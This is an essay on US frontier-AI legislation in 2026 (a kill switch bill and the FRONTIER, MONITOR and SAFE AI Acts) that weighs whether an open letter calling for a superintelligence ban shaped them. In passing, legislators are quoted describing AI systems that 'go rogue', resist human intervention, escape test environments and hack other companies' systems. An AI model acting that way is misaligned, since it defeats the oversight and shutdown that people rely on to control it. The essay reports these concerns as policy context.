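Under the bill, a company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Lieu justified the bill by saying that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention. He had held a similar view since at least 2023, so what changed was mainly his willingness to act on it. The breach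 made the bill topical, but the bill came only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so he and Moran had probably begun work on it earlier.

It is hard to tell whether the Statement influenced Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, because both had warned about AI before it was published. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi said that AI should not be released until people knew it was safe, and Tokuda called superintelligence an existential threat. A similar remark from either in 2026 would not show a change in position. Only a call to stop development, ideally with the Statement's two conditions, would suggest that the Statement had changed either member's position. Neither was among the members who announced the kill switch bill, the original FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, but members often hold opinions on subjects where someone else writes the bill.

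### The three frontier AI bills

All three bills under discussion in early December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They differ most in how much a company must do before it can release a model.

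| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer satisfy? | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Federal safety standards |
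| Difference from a prohibition | Companies may build anything the government doesn't block | Companies may release anything the government approves | Companies may build within limits the regulator sets |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision drops that protection for the industry. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

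The FRONTIER Act could stop a particular project. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that, under the July text, an official could suspend a model's "development or deployment". Officials would first have to notice a dangerous project and decide to intervene, whereas a prohibition forbids a whole kind of system before anyone starts building one.

#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would create a licensing regime under which the government must approve an advanced model before its release. Hashim and colleagues say this would, in effect, write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill fits Stuart Russell's reading of the Statement better than it fits the Statement's own text.

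Like Krishnamoorthi's proposal, the bill would not stop a company from using a superintelligent system internally. It also does not require public buy-in, so a regulator could approve a model that most Americans didn't want.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting development. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into building frontier models. It could require human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research, the process that "Pacing the Frontier" raises concerns about.

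Regulators could use these powers to postpone superintelligence for years, or they might set limits too loose to affect any company. The bill therefore lets officials make a decision that the Statement tried to settle in advance. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Beyer's role makes this the most interesting bill for judging the Statement's influence. When he responded to the Statement in October 2025, he asked only that companies and policymakers take account of the danger. Thirteen months later, his position had hardened and he was helping to write the strictest of the three bills.

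Beyer gave a more recent explanation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), he cites "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". That chorus could include the Statement, but by November it could also include the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies should show "they've done their homework". None of the three mentions the Statement.

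No record was found of Schiff or Trahan citing it in support of their bills either. The MONITOR Act announcement carried by Targeted News Service opens with a promise of "commonsense regulations". Trahan spoke at FLI's Washington conference in September, before she revised her bill, but there is no documented contact between her and FLI before she introduced the bill.

#### A better match for FLI's influence

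If FLI helped shape these bills, it more likely did so through a letter it signed on 16 September than through the Statement. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that left states free to go further. The SAFE AI Act broadly meets all three requests. Jacobs also called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", though that phrase comes up in nearly every argument about state and federal law.

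FLI signed the letter alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many others, so it would deserve only part of any credit. In the letter, the groups called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" but based their case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers. They evidently expected senators to find these more persuasive than the Statement's signatures.

The proposal for compulsory federal testing predates the Statement. It was already in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which Biometric Update covered in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

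### Could the Statement have worked slowly?

Open letters rarely change votes in the week they appear, but they may still make an idea respectable, so that politicians can take it up when something goes wrong. John Kingdon described a similar process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Advocates spend years "softening up" officials, and their proposal advances when a crisis or an election opens a "policy window". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the same image in September 2026 when he wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now", Gold reported.

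On this account, the Statement contributed to the change along with the breach and the resignation. It had already made it less embarrassing for politicians to talk about banning superintelligence when those two events made the issue urgent. But the theory predicts a long silence followed by action that members attribute to something else, which could also have happened if the Statement had no effect. Testing the theory would require predictions that could turn out to be false.

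If the Statement made a ban respectable, support for one should have started to grow before April 2026, when Mythos and the other big shocks began. Beyer's comment, Sanders's speeches and the March bill that quoted the Statement show a little movement. But Sanders was already worried about AI before the Statement, and there is no sign that a wider group of members warmed to a ban in those months. Hashim and colleagues date the change from vague statements to serious bills to "the past few months" before December.

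Apart from Sanders and Casar, the Democrats who changed position mostly chose testing, licensing, liability or emergency shutdowns. These are natural responses to a model that escapes from a test. The Statement demanded prohibition, so its influence should have made prohibition in particular easier to support. The slow-influence theory would fit these choices only if the Statement had made moderate measures look more reasonable by comparison.

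A radical demand can make a milder one easier to support. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this a "radical flank effect", and found in a 1984 study that moderate civil rights groups received more outside money as radical groups became more active. Dean Ball might be an example. He had attacked the Statement partly because he thought it would need a dangerous global authority, but by July 2026 he was working at OpenAI and had signed a milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He said that failing to plan for a slowdown would be "negligent", and that an agreement seemed to need only the US and China to begin with, according to Mowshowitz. But he didn't endorse a ban, and he didn't say that the Statement had made the milder letter easier to sign. If he or a member of Congress said so, that would be real evidence of a flank effect.

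Private documents would be better evidence still. An email from early 2026 in which an aide recommends a bill because Admiral Mike Mullen and Steve Bannon had both signed the Statement would show the coalition working as FLI intended. So would a draft bill that included the Statement's two conditions before someone cut them. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so such papers may not emerge until members give their files to an archive. Researchers could interview aides sooner, asking which warnings had influenced their bosses and noting whether any of them mentioned the Statement unprompted.
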